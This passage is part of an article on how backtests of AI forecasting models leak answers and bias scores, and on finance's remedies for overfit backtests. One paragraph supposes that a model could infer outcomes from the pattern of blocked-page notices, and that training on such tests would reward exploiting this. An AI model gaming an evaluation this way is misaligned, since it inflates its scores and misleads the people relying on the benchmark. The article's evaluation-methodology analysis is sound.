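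The reviewer withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. As a check, Wang and colleagues had it examine 3,087 pages again with more computation. The two decisions agreed on 95.7% of these pages, and the second review found later information in only 14 pages that had passed the first. Because the same model made both decisions, the check measures the reviewer's consistency and would not reveal leaks that the model missed both times. The researchers report no comparison with human judgements like the one for Agentic Time Machine.

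Wang and colleagues also found that all eight models did slightly better with the screened web than with the archive, with the average Brier score improving by less than 0.01. They conclude that any leaks the reviewer missed account for at most this lead. That holds only if the screened web contained at least as much legitimate evidence as the archive. Otherwise, leaks could have made up for the missing evidence, and their effect would be larger than the lead.

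The systems compare as follows. "Ranking" means that a present-day search engine still chooses or orders the pages.

| System | Source of pages | What may get through | What it wrongly removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench to the Future | Pages saved for each question | Ranking | Anything not saved in advance |
| Hindcast | Archived Reddit posts | Votes cast after the as-of date | Other sites; deleted and unpopular posts |
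| FutureSim | News archive | Updates to articles, if they keep their old dates | Pages that are not news |
| Forecast-Dojo | News archive | Updates to articles that keep their old dates | Pages that are not news |
| Agentic Time Machine | Live web, filter given the answer | Ranking; missed leaks; undated text | Correct predictions; pages with later updates |
| FABench archive | News and Wikipedia, by capture date | Nothing in the text, if the capture dates are right | Most pages that are not news; articles captured late |
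| FABench web search | Live web, reviewer not given the answer | Ranking; missed leaks | Undated pages; pages with later updates |

### When the filter has the answer

Agentic Time Machine blocked a *Variety* article published two days before the 2026 Oscar nominations. The question was whether *Bugonia* would be nominated for Best Picture, and *Variety* correctly predicted that it would. The filter removed the article because it strongly implied the answer, although anyone could have read it at the time and a good forecaster would have taken it into account.

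If *Variety* had predicted that *Bugonia* would not be nominated, the filter would not have blocked the article under this rule. The filter therefore tends to remove correct predictions and keep wrong ones. Suppose ten critics publish predictions before the as-of date, and six expect a nomination. If the film is nominated and the filter deletes half of the correct predictions, the forecaster finds three critics who expect a nomination and four who don't. If the film is not nominated, it finds six who expect a nomination and two who don't. In both cases the filter shifts the evidence away from the truth, so the forecaster will look less skilful than it is.

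Blocked pages can also reveal the answer. When the filter blocks a page, the forecaster receives a notice that access is restricted. If a model receives more of these notices for pages predicting a nomination than for pages predicting a snub, it could infer that the nomination happened. Pages with late dates trigger the same notice, so the signal is noisy, and there is no evidence yet that any model has exploited it. The risk would grow if developers trained forecasters on such a test, because training reinforces whatever improves the score.

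Chai and colleagues defend the filter by arguing that a missed leak does more harm than a wrongly blocked page. A missed leak lets the model copy the answer instead of forecasting, whereas a wrongly blocked page only makes it search longer, since other pages usually contain the same information. In the *Bugonia* case, the model found similar predictions from two other publications. This defence is reasonable for the Oscars, which dozens of outlets cover, but weaker for an obscure question that only one well-informed person has written about. It would also help to know how many of the 14 wrongly blocked pages contained correct predictions, which Chai and colleagues do not report.

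The outcome can influence which pages a filter removes even when the model reviewing them never sees the answer. Wang and colleagues present such a reviewer as the solution, arguing that it cannot favour one side. They are right about predictions such as *Variety*'s, which it should let through. But Paleka and colleagues point out that an article may have contradicted the eventual outcome before its publisher updated it. The original version would have misled a forecaster at the time. Because the filter removes the updated page, the backtest lacks that misleading evidence and makes the forecaster look better than it should.

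Whether a page is updated also depends on what happened. If a space agency launches a rocket on schedule, it will probably add the launch to its mission page, and the reviewer will withhold the page. But if the launch slips without an announcement, the page may stay unchanged and pass review. Even a reviewer who doesn't know the answer would therefore remove more pages about events that took place than about events that didn't. An archive of pages captured before the as-of date avoids this problem because later events can't remove copies from it.

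### What a poor score without search can show

Even with a clean search tool, a model may know outcomes from training, and most of the models in FABench came out after its as-of date. Wang and colleagues conclude from the scores without search that none of the models appears to know the outcomes. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a Brier score of about 0.202, not far below the baseline of 0.25.

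The conclusion is too strong. A score of 0.202 rules out that the model recalled most of the outcomes, but it could have recalled some. Suppose it knew a share *k* of the answers perfectly, which gives a Brier score of 0 on those questions, and scored 0.25 on the others. Its average would be

$$(1-k)\times 0.25 = 0.202$$

so *k* would be about 19%, or 55 of the 287 questions. If its honest forecasts were better than 0.25, there is less room for recall, but nobody knows how good they were.

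Recalling the answers to about nine questions would be enough to change the ranking. With both the archive and the web, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Opus 5.5 by about 0.008. If a model perfectly recalls the answer to a question on which it would otherwise have scored 0.25, its average over the 287 questions falls by 0.0009.

The training cutoffs are better evidence. The argument is fairly strong for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, because their developers state cutoffs before the as-of date, though their fine-tuning data may be more recent. It is weaker for the open models, because the researchers estimated most of those cutoffs themselves.

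They made a more targeted check with an earlier set of questions, posed in March 2026. Of these, 110 had resolved by the end of April, so reports of their outcomes were the most likely to be in the training data. Without search, three models released after March scored between 0.173 and 0.185 on these 110 questions. Forecasting the overall share of yes answers every time would have scored 0.185. This makes widespread recall less likely but again does not rule it out, because a model that did not know that share and recalled no outcomes might have scored worse.

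A model may be able to infer an outcome without having read about it. One of Wang and colleagues' example questions asks whether GPT-6 would be released by 30 September 2026, and two of the models they tested are versions of GPT-6. A model with access to its own name can infer that the release happened. The program the researchers used to run these two models also includes the current date in its instructions, so the models could infer that the pretended date of 1 July had passed.

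FutureSearch tested more directly for recall in Claude Opus 5, whose May 2026 cutoff falls close to the as-of dates in the third edition of Bench to the Future. It asked the model about five hard-to-guess events from that month, such as the winners of the Kentucky Derby and the Eurovision Song Contest, and the model got all five wrong. Opus 5's lead over other models was no larger on questions that resolved soon after the cutoff. In its biggest wins, every source that mattered had appeared before the as-of date and was also available to the other models.

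FutureSearch also looked for suspicious confidence. Claude Opus 5 was at least 98% certain less often than most of the other models, and it was never the only model to be nearly certain and right. This check is good at finding a few recalled answers, which an average over hundreds of questions would hide. It would miss partial recall, which can improve a score without making the model nearly certain.

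## How the choice of questions gives answers away

Logical leakage occurs when a question's presence in a backtest reveals its answer. Backtests use questions that have already resolved, and some questions can resolve early in only one way. A forecaster can sometimes deduce the answer to such a question even if it has learned nothing about the outcome from training or search.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" Suppose a forecasting site published it in 2021 and a tester reuses it in 2025. The answer is no, because the Queen died in 2022. A "yes" could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. A forecaster that knows it is being tested in 2025 on a settled question can therefore rule out "yes" without knowing anything about her health.

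### Events that had to happen early

Suppose 100 questions of the form "will X happen by December?" are posed in January, and each event has a 20% chance of happening. By June, 10 of the events have happened, and a tester collects every question that has resolved. The other 90 questions are still open because they can't resolve to "no" until December, so the test contains only the 10 questions whose answer is "yes".

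An honest forecaster who gives each event a 20% chance scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 on this test, far worse than the 0.25 scored by someone who always answers 50%. A forecaster that notices every answer is yes can always answer 100% and score a perfect 0. If the tester had waited until December and used all 100 questions, about 20 of the events would have happened. The honest forecaster would then have scored about 0.16, and the one that always answers 100% would have scored about 0.80.

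A forecaster can benefit from the way questions were chosen without detecting it. One that overestimates the probability of dramatic events and gives them all 80% scores 0.04 in June, but would score 0.52 in December.

Statisticians call the general problem the forecaster's dilemma. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) points out that the public often judges forecasts only after a disaster, which rewards forecasters who always predict disaster. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) likewise criticises recent studies of weather models for scoring only the forecasts issued when an extreme event occurred, so that false alarms don't lower a model's score. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by their stated probability instead and checking how often the event followed. About a fifth of the events that a forecaster put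 at 20% should happen. Nobody can make that check on the June test, because the tester left out the events that didn't happen.

Paleka and colleagues propose keeping a question only if the tester could by now have verified every possible answer. For the December questions, this means waiting for the deadline and then using all 100, whether or not they resolved early. The rule reduces the number of usable questions, since a tester in June cannot use any of the 100. It is especially restrictive for new models, because only questions with deadlines in their short window of clean events qualify.

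Earlier datasets did not follow this rule. Halawi and colleagues selected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including some with much later deadlines, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the dataset concerned events that had resolved early and so required no forecasting. They also examined an early version of the dataset in *PROPHET* (Tao, Bai and colleagues, 2025), which contained questions resolved by August 2024. At least 10% of those questions were trivial for a forecaster who knew that they had resolved by then.

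If all of these questions resembled the 20% events above, a forecaster that used the trick would score 0.64 better on each than one that didn't. Averaged over the whole dataset, the advantage would be 0.024 for Halawi and colleagues' questions and 0.064 for PROPHET. By comparison, the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differed by about 0.008 on FABench, Wang and colleagues' test. The real advantage from the trick may be smaller, because some of the events probably looked more likely than 20% beforehand. Paleka and colleagues have no proof that any system exploited the trick.

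### Questions written from news reports

Forecasting sites supply a limited number of good questions, so some researchers have a language model write more from news articles after the event. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, built the Daily Oracle test this way. Each day, their program picks six articles, three at random and three on prominent topics. From each article that reports a new event, a model writes two yes-or-no questions and two multiple-choice questions, with the publication date as the resolution date. The prompt specifies that the answer to the first yes-or-no question should be "yes" and the answer to the second "no". The model also invents three wrong options for each multiple-choice question. A final filter scores the questions on seven criteria, including whether the wording gives away the answer. The version that Dai and colleagues tested has 31,510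 questions from 2020 to 2024.

News mostly covers things that happened. A newspaper is much more likely to report that schools in Nevada closed this week than that schools in Washington stayed open. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their questions therefore leave out events that could have happened but didn't.

The questions also tend to be too specific. One asks whether a recall of apple juice over arsenic would grow to include several brands and 133,500 cases by September 2024. Before the event, a sensible forecaster would have given such an exact outcome perhaps a 1% chance. The answer was yes, so that forecast would have received a Brier score of 0.98, where 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster that knows how the test was made can guess that the number came from a news report. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of Daily Oracle consists of questions nobody would have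 asked beforehand, though they call this judgement subjective.

Requiring equal numbers of yes and no answers does not remove the clues, because the model writing the questions often produces a "no" question by altering a reported fact. One question asks whether the key prosecution witness in the New York hush money trial would be "someone other than Michael Cohen", and the odd phrasing suggests the correct answer, no. The invented options in multiple-choice questions can also be implausible. A question about the rise in Apple's share price over the first half of 2024 includes 149.5% among its four options. Dai and colleagues suggest that implausible options are one reason models beat random guessing by more on multiple-choice questions than on yes-or-no ones.

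Paleka and colleagues tested how well a model with no information about recent events could answer questions using such clues. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, to pick the answer from the question alone. They trained it on earlier questions and tested it on later ones.

| Questions | Accuracy by chance | DeBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle, four options | 25% | up to 80% |
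| Daily Oracle's method with a newer model and better prompts, four options | 25% | 55% |
| Metaculus, yes or no | 50% | 55% |
| Manifold, yes or no | 50% | 59% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model that Dai and colleagues tested, answered only 62% of the multiple-choice questions from 2024 correctly without search. The comparison with DeBERTa is not quite fair, since DeBERTa had trained on earlier Daily Oracle questions and could learn patterns in how the program wrote them. Those earlier questions also contain some real news, which may have helped DeBERTa with later ones. But its accuracy was close to chance on questions that people wrote before the event, so it had probably learned little about forecasting in general. The test shows that a developer who trains a system on such questions could raise its score without improving its forecasts, though it does not show that Sonnet's score was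 inflated.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) asks for short written answers, so it doesn't need invented answer options. However, its questions also come from news articles, and according to Wang and colleagues, more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer in their text before editing. Editing can remove the answer, but the articles still determine which events the questions cover.

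Questions written from later news also tend to leave out things that no longer exist. Paleka and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that closes in early 2025. In 2024, someone could reasonably have asked what its revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025, and the correct answer would have been zero. A program writing questions from the news of late 2025 is unlikely to produce a question about the company. Leaving out such cases inflates the score of any forecaster that assumes companies will survive. This is a form of survivorship bias, which also affects records of investment funds.

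Researchers avoid these problems if they write the questions before the outcomes are known. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents write 1,499 questions and resolve them several months later. They estimate that about 96% of the system's questions are verifiable and unambiguous, a higher rate than on Metaculus. The researchers have to wait for the outcomes once, but can then reuse the questions to backtest other systems.

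### Keeping questions because the evidence was good

Even a well-written question may be a poor test of a search system if the archive hardly mentions its subject, so researchers sometimes drop questions with too little evidence. This is harmless if they judge the amount of evidence without looking at the outcome, but some have checked whether the evidence supports the answer that turned out to be correct.

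Ye and colleagues did so in Hindcast, which uses archived Reddit posts. They started with 3,427 Polymarket questions that had resolved yes or no. For each question, the model Qwen3-32B ran five searches for each answer and graded the results. Explicit evidence for an answer earned two points, vague evidence earned one, and evidence against it cost one:

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{strong} + \text{weak} - \text{contrary}$$

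The model then compared the two scores and labelled the question's evidence as strong, weak or absent. Ye and colleagues kept only questions with strong evidence. They describe the procedure as scoring how strongly the posts support "the resolved side", meaning the correct answer.

A filter of this kind favours systems that search. Suppose Reddit has the correct answer to 70 of 100 questions and the wrong answer to the other 30. A system that follows Reddit with 80% confidence scores 0.04 when Reddit is right and 0.64 when it is wrong, an average of 0.22. A system without search that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25, so searching improves the score by 0.03. If a filter then removes half of the 30 questions that Reddit gets wrong, the searching system's average improves to 0.146. Searching now appears to improve the score by about 0.10, although neither system has changed.

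The size of this effect in Hindcast is uncertain because the written procedure doesn't specify whether a question with strong evidence for the wrong answer could also pass. Some misleading evidence did get through. For example, many entertainment questions were about whether a particular song would top the Billboard chart, and nearly all resolved "no". Models that searched found fans' enthusiasm and often abandoned a correct forecast.

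The models also often failed to find the evidence that had qualified a question for the test. The filter had rated all 216 final questions as strongly covered, but each of the nine models found strong evidence for only 20 to 100 of them on average. Qwen3-32B, which had also done the filtering, found it most often. Its Brier score improved by 0.055 with search, and the filter probably accounts for some of that improvement.

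Forecast-Dojo, which uses archived news, filters its questions differently. It excludes events for which the market was already nearly certain of the outcome that occurred. Suppose a market gives each of 100 events a 97% chance, and 97 of them happen. The filter removes those 97 and keeps the three that didn't happen, so the market gets a Brier score of 0.94 on what remains, although its prices were perfectly calibrated. This bias makes the market look worse than it was, so it doesn't undermine the finding that all 12 models tested did worse than the market.

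PROPHET has a filter that uses the correct answer in its formula. Tao and colleagues wanted only questions that a forecaster could infer from the news. For each article, they estimate how much the reported event raises the probability of the correct answer:

$$\text{support} = P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{event happens}) - P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{event does not happen})$$

The probabilities are for a hypothetical world in which someone makes the event happen or prevents it. The researchers calculate them from a language model's estimates. A question enters the main set if at least one article has a support above 0.7. In the current version, which covers questions resolved in January 2025, 612 questions passed and 43 failed.

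As a check, Tao and colleagues gave a model the 20 articles with the highest support for each question. Its Brier score improved by 0.0835 on the questions that passed the filter and by 0.0176 on the others. They conclude that the measure identifies useful articles, but they had picked the articles for supporting the correct answer, so an improvement was expected. They also argue that large gains from the best articles show that few articles leak the outcome, but leaked outcomes would produce large gains too. The filter probably did little harm in this version, since it removed only 7% of the 655 questions. The average improvement across all of them would have been 0.079.

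A tester can choose difficult questions without using the outcome. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, selected 150 questions while the markets were still open. They dropped those priced below 10% or above 90% and kept at most one question per event. The market's opening prices had a Brier score of 0.215 on the 144 questions scored so far, so the outcomes were still uncertain after filtering. In a backtest, a tester could apply the same limits to stored prices from the as-of date. To ensure there is enough evidence, the tester could also require a minimum number of relevant posts from before that date, whichever answer they supported.

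### Balancing yes and no

In Hindcast's original pool, 83% of the questions resolved "no". *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) used a sample of 500 ForecastBench questions from prediction platforms, and 85% of those questions resolved "no". Giving every question in that sample a 15% chance of "yes" would earn a Brier score of 0.13. Ye and colleagues chose 106 questions that resolved "yes" and 110 that resolved "no" for Hindcast, to stop such constant guesses from doing well.

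Balancing also selects questions by outcome. With 83% of answers being no, a tester can get a balanced set by keeping every "yes" and one in five of the "no" questions. Of 100 events with a true chance of 5%, about 5 happen and 95 do not, so the test keeps 5 and 19. In general, an event with an honest probability *p* happens in the balanced test with probability

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)/5}$$

which is 21% when *p* is 5%. A forecaster who correctly gives these events 5% scores 0.190, while one who exaggerates and gives them 21% scores 0.165. Comparing models with the crowd does not solve this problem, because well-calibrated market prices suffer the same distortion.

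A tester who knows the sampling rates can correct for them by giving each "no" question five times the weight when averaging the scores. A simpler option is to leave the set unbalanced and report a constant guess's score beside the model's. In FABench, where 62% of the answers are yes, the constant guess scores 0.236 and the best system scores about 0.173.

### How the mix changes the ranking

The mix of easy and hard questions can decide which of two forecasters comes out ahead, even if nothing has leaked. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 even-odds questions and 50 questions about rare events that happen 5% of the time. Forecaster A predicts every rare event perfectly but answers 50% on all the even-odds questions. Forecaster B gives every rare event 5%, which scores 0.0475 on average, but improves on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15. Their overall scores are

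$$A = 0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.125$$

$$B = 0.5 \times 0.15 + 0.5 \times 0.0475 \approx 0.10$$

B wins, although someone who wants warnings of rare disasters would be better served by A. The result depends on the share of even-odds questions in the test:

| Even-odds questions | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.099 |
| 32% | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 20% | 0.050 | 0.068 |

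A tester can therefore reverse the ranking by adding questions about rare events. Separate scores for each kind of question would show where each forecaster is strong.

Topics have a similar effect. In FABench, the eight models' average scores correspond to a Brier score of roughly 0.14 on health questions and 0.26 on questions about culture, so a test with more health questions would make the same models look better. The exact figures are unreliable because there are only 24 health questions and 16 culture questions.

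Question sources tend to favour certain topics and templates. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count of ForecastBench's 2024 question bank in which half of the 6,402 questions come from one database of armed conflicts. These questions follow two templates. One is whether a country will have more events of a certain type over 30 days than its average over the previous year. About half of the bank's Polymarket questions are about sports. ForecastBench limits the imbalance by taking half of each test from forecasting platforms, but a good overall score could still hide poor forecasts on topics with few questions.

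Attempts to remove unsuitable questions can skew the mix further. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, hosts many personal questions, such as whether the person asking will lift weights today. Researchers often exclude these by requiring a minimum number of forecasters. Paleka and colleagues found that this also removes many reasonable questions, especially those that resolve too quickly to attract many forecasters.

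### Fixed rules and their exceptions

Wang and colleagues designed FABench so that outcomes would not influence the choice of questions. For questions about numbers, fixed rules set the threshold from values published before the as-of date of 1 July 2026. The threshold for an official statistic is usually the latest first-published figure, and for a share price it is the closing price on 30 June. For a film, it is the opening-weekend takings of the film's predecessor. One question asks whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. It took $43.1 million, less than every published forecast. The fixed rule prevents a question writer who knows this result from choosing a threshold that makes the question easy or hard.

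Fixed rules for choosing questions also help avoid leaving out subjects that have since disappeared. For questions about company earnings, Wang and colleagues took 45 large companies in a fixed order from lists published before 1 July. A company that collapsed later in the summer would still have been on those lists.

The researchers disclose several exceptions in the first release. The agents that wrote the questions on geopolitics, sports, culture and weather, and some of the health questions, searched the open web, where they could see outcomes. The agents for the other domains used only sources dated before 1 July, but El Lahib and colleagues found that dated pages often contain later information. Human experts made the final selection of the 33 Polymarket questions, all of which had already resolved.

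If the agents with open web access had favoured events that happened, their domains should have a higher share of yes answers. The share is 62% both in the four domains written entirely with open web access and in the four written from dated sources (both groups include a few Polymarket questions). This is some reassurance, but the comparison would not detect a preference for surprising outcomes, whether yes or no.

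Early resolution is a more serious weakness. Deadlines in FABench run up to 184 days after 1 July, but every question had resolved within 78 days, by 17 September. Some late deadlines are harmless because they only limit when a result must be published, and the result could be yes or no. But 111 questions ask whether an event will occur by a certain date, such as whether GPT-6 would be released by 30 September. The set includes only Polymarket questions resolved by 16 September, so this one could be included only if the answer was yes.

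A forecaster with access to the test date, as the two GPT-6 models had, could use the same reasoning on any such question with a deadline after that date. Wang and colleagues do not report how many questions this affects. The selection of agent-written questions was probably not distorted much, because only 7 of the 292 candidates were left unresolved. The risk is greater for the Polymarket questions, because the researchers searched only for markets that had already resolved. After the last deadline passes at the start of January 2027, they could check the effect by adding the markets that were still open in September and scoring the models again.

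## What finance learned about misleading backtests

Researchers in finance made most of these mistakes first. They have tested trading rules on past prices for decades, and rules that did well in a backtest have often done worse than expected once people invested in them. Some of the field's remedies correct the data used in a backtest, and others adjust for the number of rules a researcher tried before choosing one.

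### Data as investors saw them

In November 2001 the energy company Enron cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by more than half a billion dollars, and the next month it filed for bankruptcy. Suppose a researcher backtests a rule that buys companies with fast-growing profits, using an as-of date in early 2001. If the database contains the corrected profits, the rule may avoid Enron, although investors at the time saw only the inflated ones. Point-in-time databases address this problem by keeping every figure as first published, with its publication date, and storing corrections as separate entries.

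The publication date matters even if nobody revises the figure. A company may not publish its results for the year to December until March, so a rule that trades on them in January uses information that no investor had.

Price records also change over time. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) rebuilt 97 predictors of share returns from published studies. They could not reproduce the original results exactly, partly because of changes in CRSP, the standard database of US share prices.

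Enron also illustrates survivorship bias. A backtest that uses only the companies listed today leaves out Enron and every other company that failed. Suppose that, of 100 listed companies, 80 gained 10% and the other 20 went bankrupt, wiping out their shareholders. The survivors' average return is 10%, but an investor who put equal amounts into all 100 lost 12%. Researchers therefore need the list of companies as it stood on each past date, along with what shareholders lost when a company disappeared. The same applies to investment funds, since fund groups often close their worst performers.

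A third data problem arises when the outcomes of training examples overlap the test period. Suppose researchers build a statistical model to predict returns over the following three months, training it on data from before 1 July and testing it on data from that date onward. A training example dated 1 May includes the return up to 1 August, so the training data contains information about July. Marcos López de Prado, a fund manager and researcher, recommends *purging*, which means removing every training example whose outcome period overlaps the test period.

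Some tests also train the model on data from after the test period, to make use of the whole record. If the test ends on 31 December, a training example from 5 January may include an average of the previous month's prices, most of which come from December. López de Prado therefore adds an *embargo*, a gap after the test period that is excluded from the training data. The right length depends on how long past market data affects the model's inputs.

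### How good the best worthless strategy looks

A researcher who tries many trading rules and keeps the best can get a misleading backtest even with clean data. In *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance*, Bailey, Ger and colleagues describe a financial adviser who writes to 10,240 people, telling half that a share will rise and half that it will fall. A month later, the adviser does the same with the 5,120 people who received the correct forecast. After ten rounds, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row, and they would be impressed only because they don't know about the other letters.

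To measure this effect, finance needs a score for trading strategies. The usual one is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. If *μ* is the average, *σ*ᵣ the standard deviation and *q* the number of returns in a year, the annual Sharpe ratio is

$$SR = \frac{\mu}{\sigma_r}\sqrt{q}$$

A strategy that beats the safe investment by an average of 0.5% a month, with a standard deviation of 2%, has an annualized Sharpe ratio of 0.25 × √12 = 0.87. A higher ratio is better. A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its ratio measured over *y* years of data varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√*y*.

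Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculate how good the best of *N* independent, worthless strategies will look on average:

$$E[\text{best}] \approx \sigma\,\big(a - \gamma a + \gamma b\big), \qquad a = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N-1}{N}\right), \quad b = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{Ne-1}{Ne}\right)$$

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the measured Sharpe ratios across the strategies, *γ* is about 0.577 and *e* is about 2.718. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance from the average of a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33 means that 99% of values are less than 2.33 standard deviations above the average. With *N* = 100, *a* is 2.33 and *b* is 2.68. The formula weights *a* by 1 − *γ* = 0.423 and *b* by *γ* = 0.577, so the expected best is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53 standard deviations. On one year of data *σ* is about 1, so someone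 who tries 100 worthless strategies should expect the best to have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5, which most investors would consider excellent. A simulation in the blog post *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) gave 2.50.

A longer backtest reduces the luck, because *σ* falls as 1/√*y*. Setting the expected best equal to some target and solving for *y* gives the minimum backtest length:

$$y_{\min} \approx \left(\frac{E[\text{best over one year}]}{\text{target}}\right)^2$$

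| Independent strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, one year of data | Years needed to bring it down to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 10.6 |

If a researcher tests 45 independent worthless strategies on five years of data, the chance that at least one reaches a Sharpe ratio of 1 is about 44%, and it rises to 72% for 100 strategies. Bailey and colleagues therefore overstate the risk when they conclude that trying more than 45 makes such a result "almost guaranteed". But 44% is still far too high for an investor, so having the minimum length of data for the number of strategies tried is only a first check.

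The formula also assumes the tries are independent, which they seldom are. Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched for the best monthly trading rule. They varied the day of purchase, the number of days to hold, the loss at which to sell, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall, which made 8,800 combinations. The best one had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, even though the prices were unpredictable. A significance test that ignored the search gave a less than 1% chance that the true ratio was below zero.

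For 8,800 independent tries over the same period, the formula predicts a best ratio of about 1.9. The result of 1.27 matches its prediction for about 100 independent tries. That figure is rough because it comes from a single simulated price history, but we would expect a result below 1.9 because the tries are not independent. A rule that buys on the 11th of the month and one that buys on the 12th hold the share on mostly the same days, so they are close to being a single try.

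### Raising the standard of proof

Instead of asking whether a strategy beat zero, an investor can ask whether it beat the best result that luck would produce. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, combine this idea with a correction for returns that don't follow a bell curve. If *SR*₀ is the expected best from the formula above, the deflated Sharpe ratio is

$$DSR = \Phi\left(\frac{(SR - SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - s\,SR + \frac{k-1}{4}SR^2}}\right)$$

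*T* is the number of returns, and both Sharpe ratios are per period, such as per day. The skewness *s* is negative if large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis *k* is high if extreme gains or losses are common. Negative skewness and high kurtosis make a good record less reliable, because a strategy may not have had a large loss yet. The function Φ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.95.

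*Deflated Sharpe Ratio* works through a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days, the best of 100 tries. The variance of the Sharpe ratios across the tries is 0.5, so *σ* is 0.71 and the hurdle *SR*₀ is 0.71 × 2.53 = 1.79. The strategy's returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10, which means occasional heavy losses. The deflated ratio is 0.90, so the strategy fails the 0.95 standard. If the researcher had tried only this strategy, the hurdle would have been zero and the deflated ratio above 0.9999.

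It is safer to treat 0.90 as the result of a significance test than as a 90% chance that the strategy makes money, which is how the post interprets it. The chance that a strategy is real also depends on how common real strategies are among those researchers try, and the formula leaves that out.

The result is sensitive to *σ*. Bailey and López de Prado (2021) warn in *Finance Is Not Excused* that as few as three tries can make a Sharpe ratio of 1 over ten years of daily returns unconvincing. This requires Sharpe ratios to vary between tries by much more than luck alone would produce. If luck were the only source of variation, *σ* would be 0.32, and the deflated ratio would fall below 0.95 only at about nine tries. Even that is strict, since the best of nine worthless strategies has only a 0.7% chance of reaching a ratio of 1 over ten years. It is strict because the best strategy must beat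 the average best result expected from luck by the same margin that a single strategy would need to beat zero.

Academic studies of share returns more often report a *t*-statistic, the average return divided by its standard error. For a trading strategy, this is roughly the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. By convention, a value above 2 counts as significant, because a worthless predictor gets that far from zero only about 5% of the time in a single test. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) compares testing many strategies to testing a useless headache pill in 20 colours, where on average one colour will seem to work.

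Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu concluded in 2016 that a t-statistic threshold of 2 is too lenient given how many predictors researchers have published, and proposed about 3 for new ones. Among 100 worthless predictors, about five would pass a threshold of 2. If the predictors are independent, there is a 24% chance that at least one would pass a threshold of 3. Readers can apply the higher threshold without knowing what each researcher tried, but because it ignores that history, it is too low for someone who tried thousands of predictors and too high for someone who tested a single idea.

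The econometrician Halbert White took a different approach in 2000 with the Reality Check, which estimates the effect of luck from the strategies' own records:

1. Calculate each strategy's average daily gain over a benchmark, such as holding the whole market, and note the largest.
2. Build an artificial record by drawing days at random from the real one, with repeats allowed. Draw them in short runs, to keep the links between neighbouring days, and use the same days for every strategy.
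3. Subtract each strategy's real average from its artificial one, so that no strategy has a true advantage, and note the largest remainder.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often the artificial maximum is at least as large as the real one.

If that happens in 30% of the artificial records, the best strategy's lead could easily be luck. All strategies share the same days, so similar ones stay similar and nobody has to guess how many independent tries they amount to. But adding many poor, erratic strategies can raise the artificial maximum and hide a good one. The original test also considers only the best performer. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) describes a stepwise extension by Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf that identifies every strategy with a significant advantage while limiting the chance of even one false discovery.

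### Does the winner keep winning?

The most familiar protection against overfitting is a hold-out, where the researcher designs a strategy on one part of the historical data and tests it on the rest. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, consider this unreliable in finance. The researcher usually knows what markets did in the held-out period, and that knowledge can influence the design. A short hold-out gives a noisy result, and a long one takes away data needed to develop the strategy. Someone who tries enough strategies will also find one that does well in both parts by luck.

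They propose using every part of the record for both purposes. A small example shows how this works. Three strategies have the following returns, in per cent, in four equal blocks of time:

| Strategy | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Z | −1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

We choose two blocks, pick the strategy with the highest total return in them, and see how it ranks in the other two. In blocks A and B, strategy X has the highest return, at 6%, but in C and D it loses 3% and comes last. In five of the six ways to choose two blocks out of four, the winner comes last in the remaining blocks, and in the sixth it comes second. The winner therefore falls below the median in five of six splits, so the probability of backtest overfitting is 83%. Choosing the past winner works poorly here because the high returns of X and Z each come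 from a single good block.

A real application uses more blocks and usually the Sharpe ratio. Sixteen blocks can be divided into two halves in 12,870 ways. For each division, let *r* be the winner's rank among the *N* strategies in the other half, with *N* the best. The method converts the rank into

$$\omega = \frac{r}{N+1}, \qquad \lambda = \ln\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}$$

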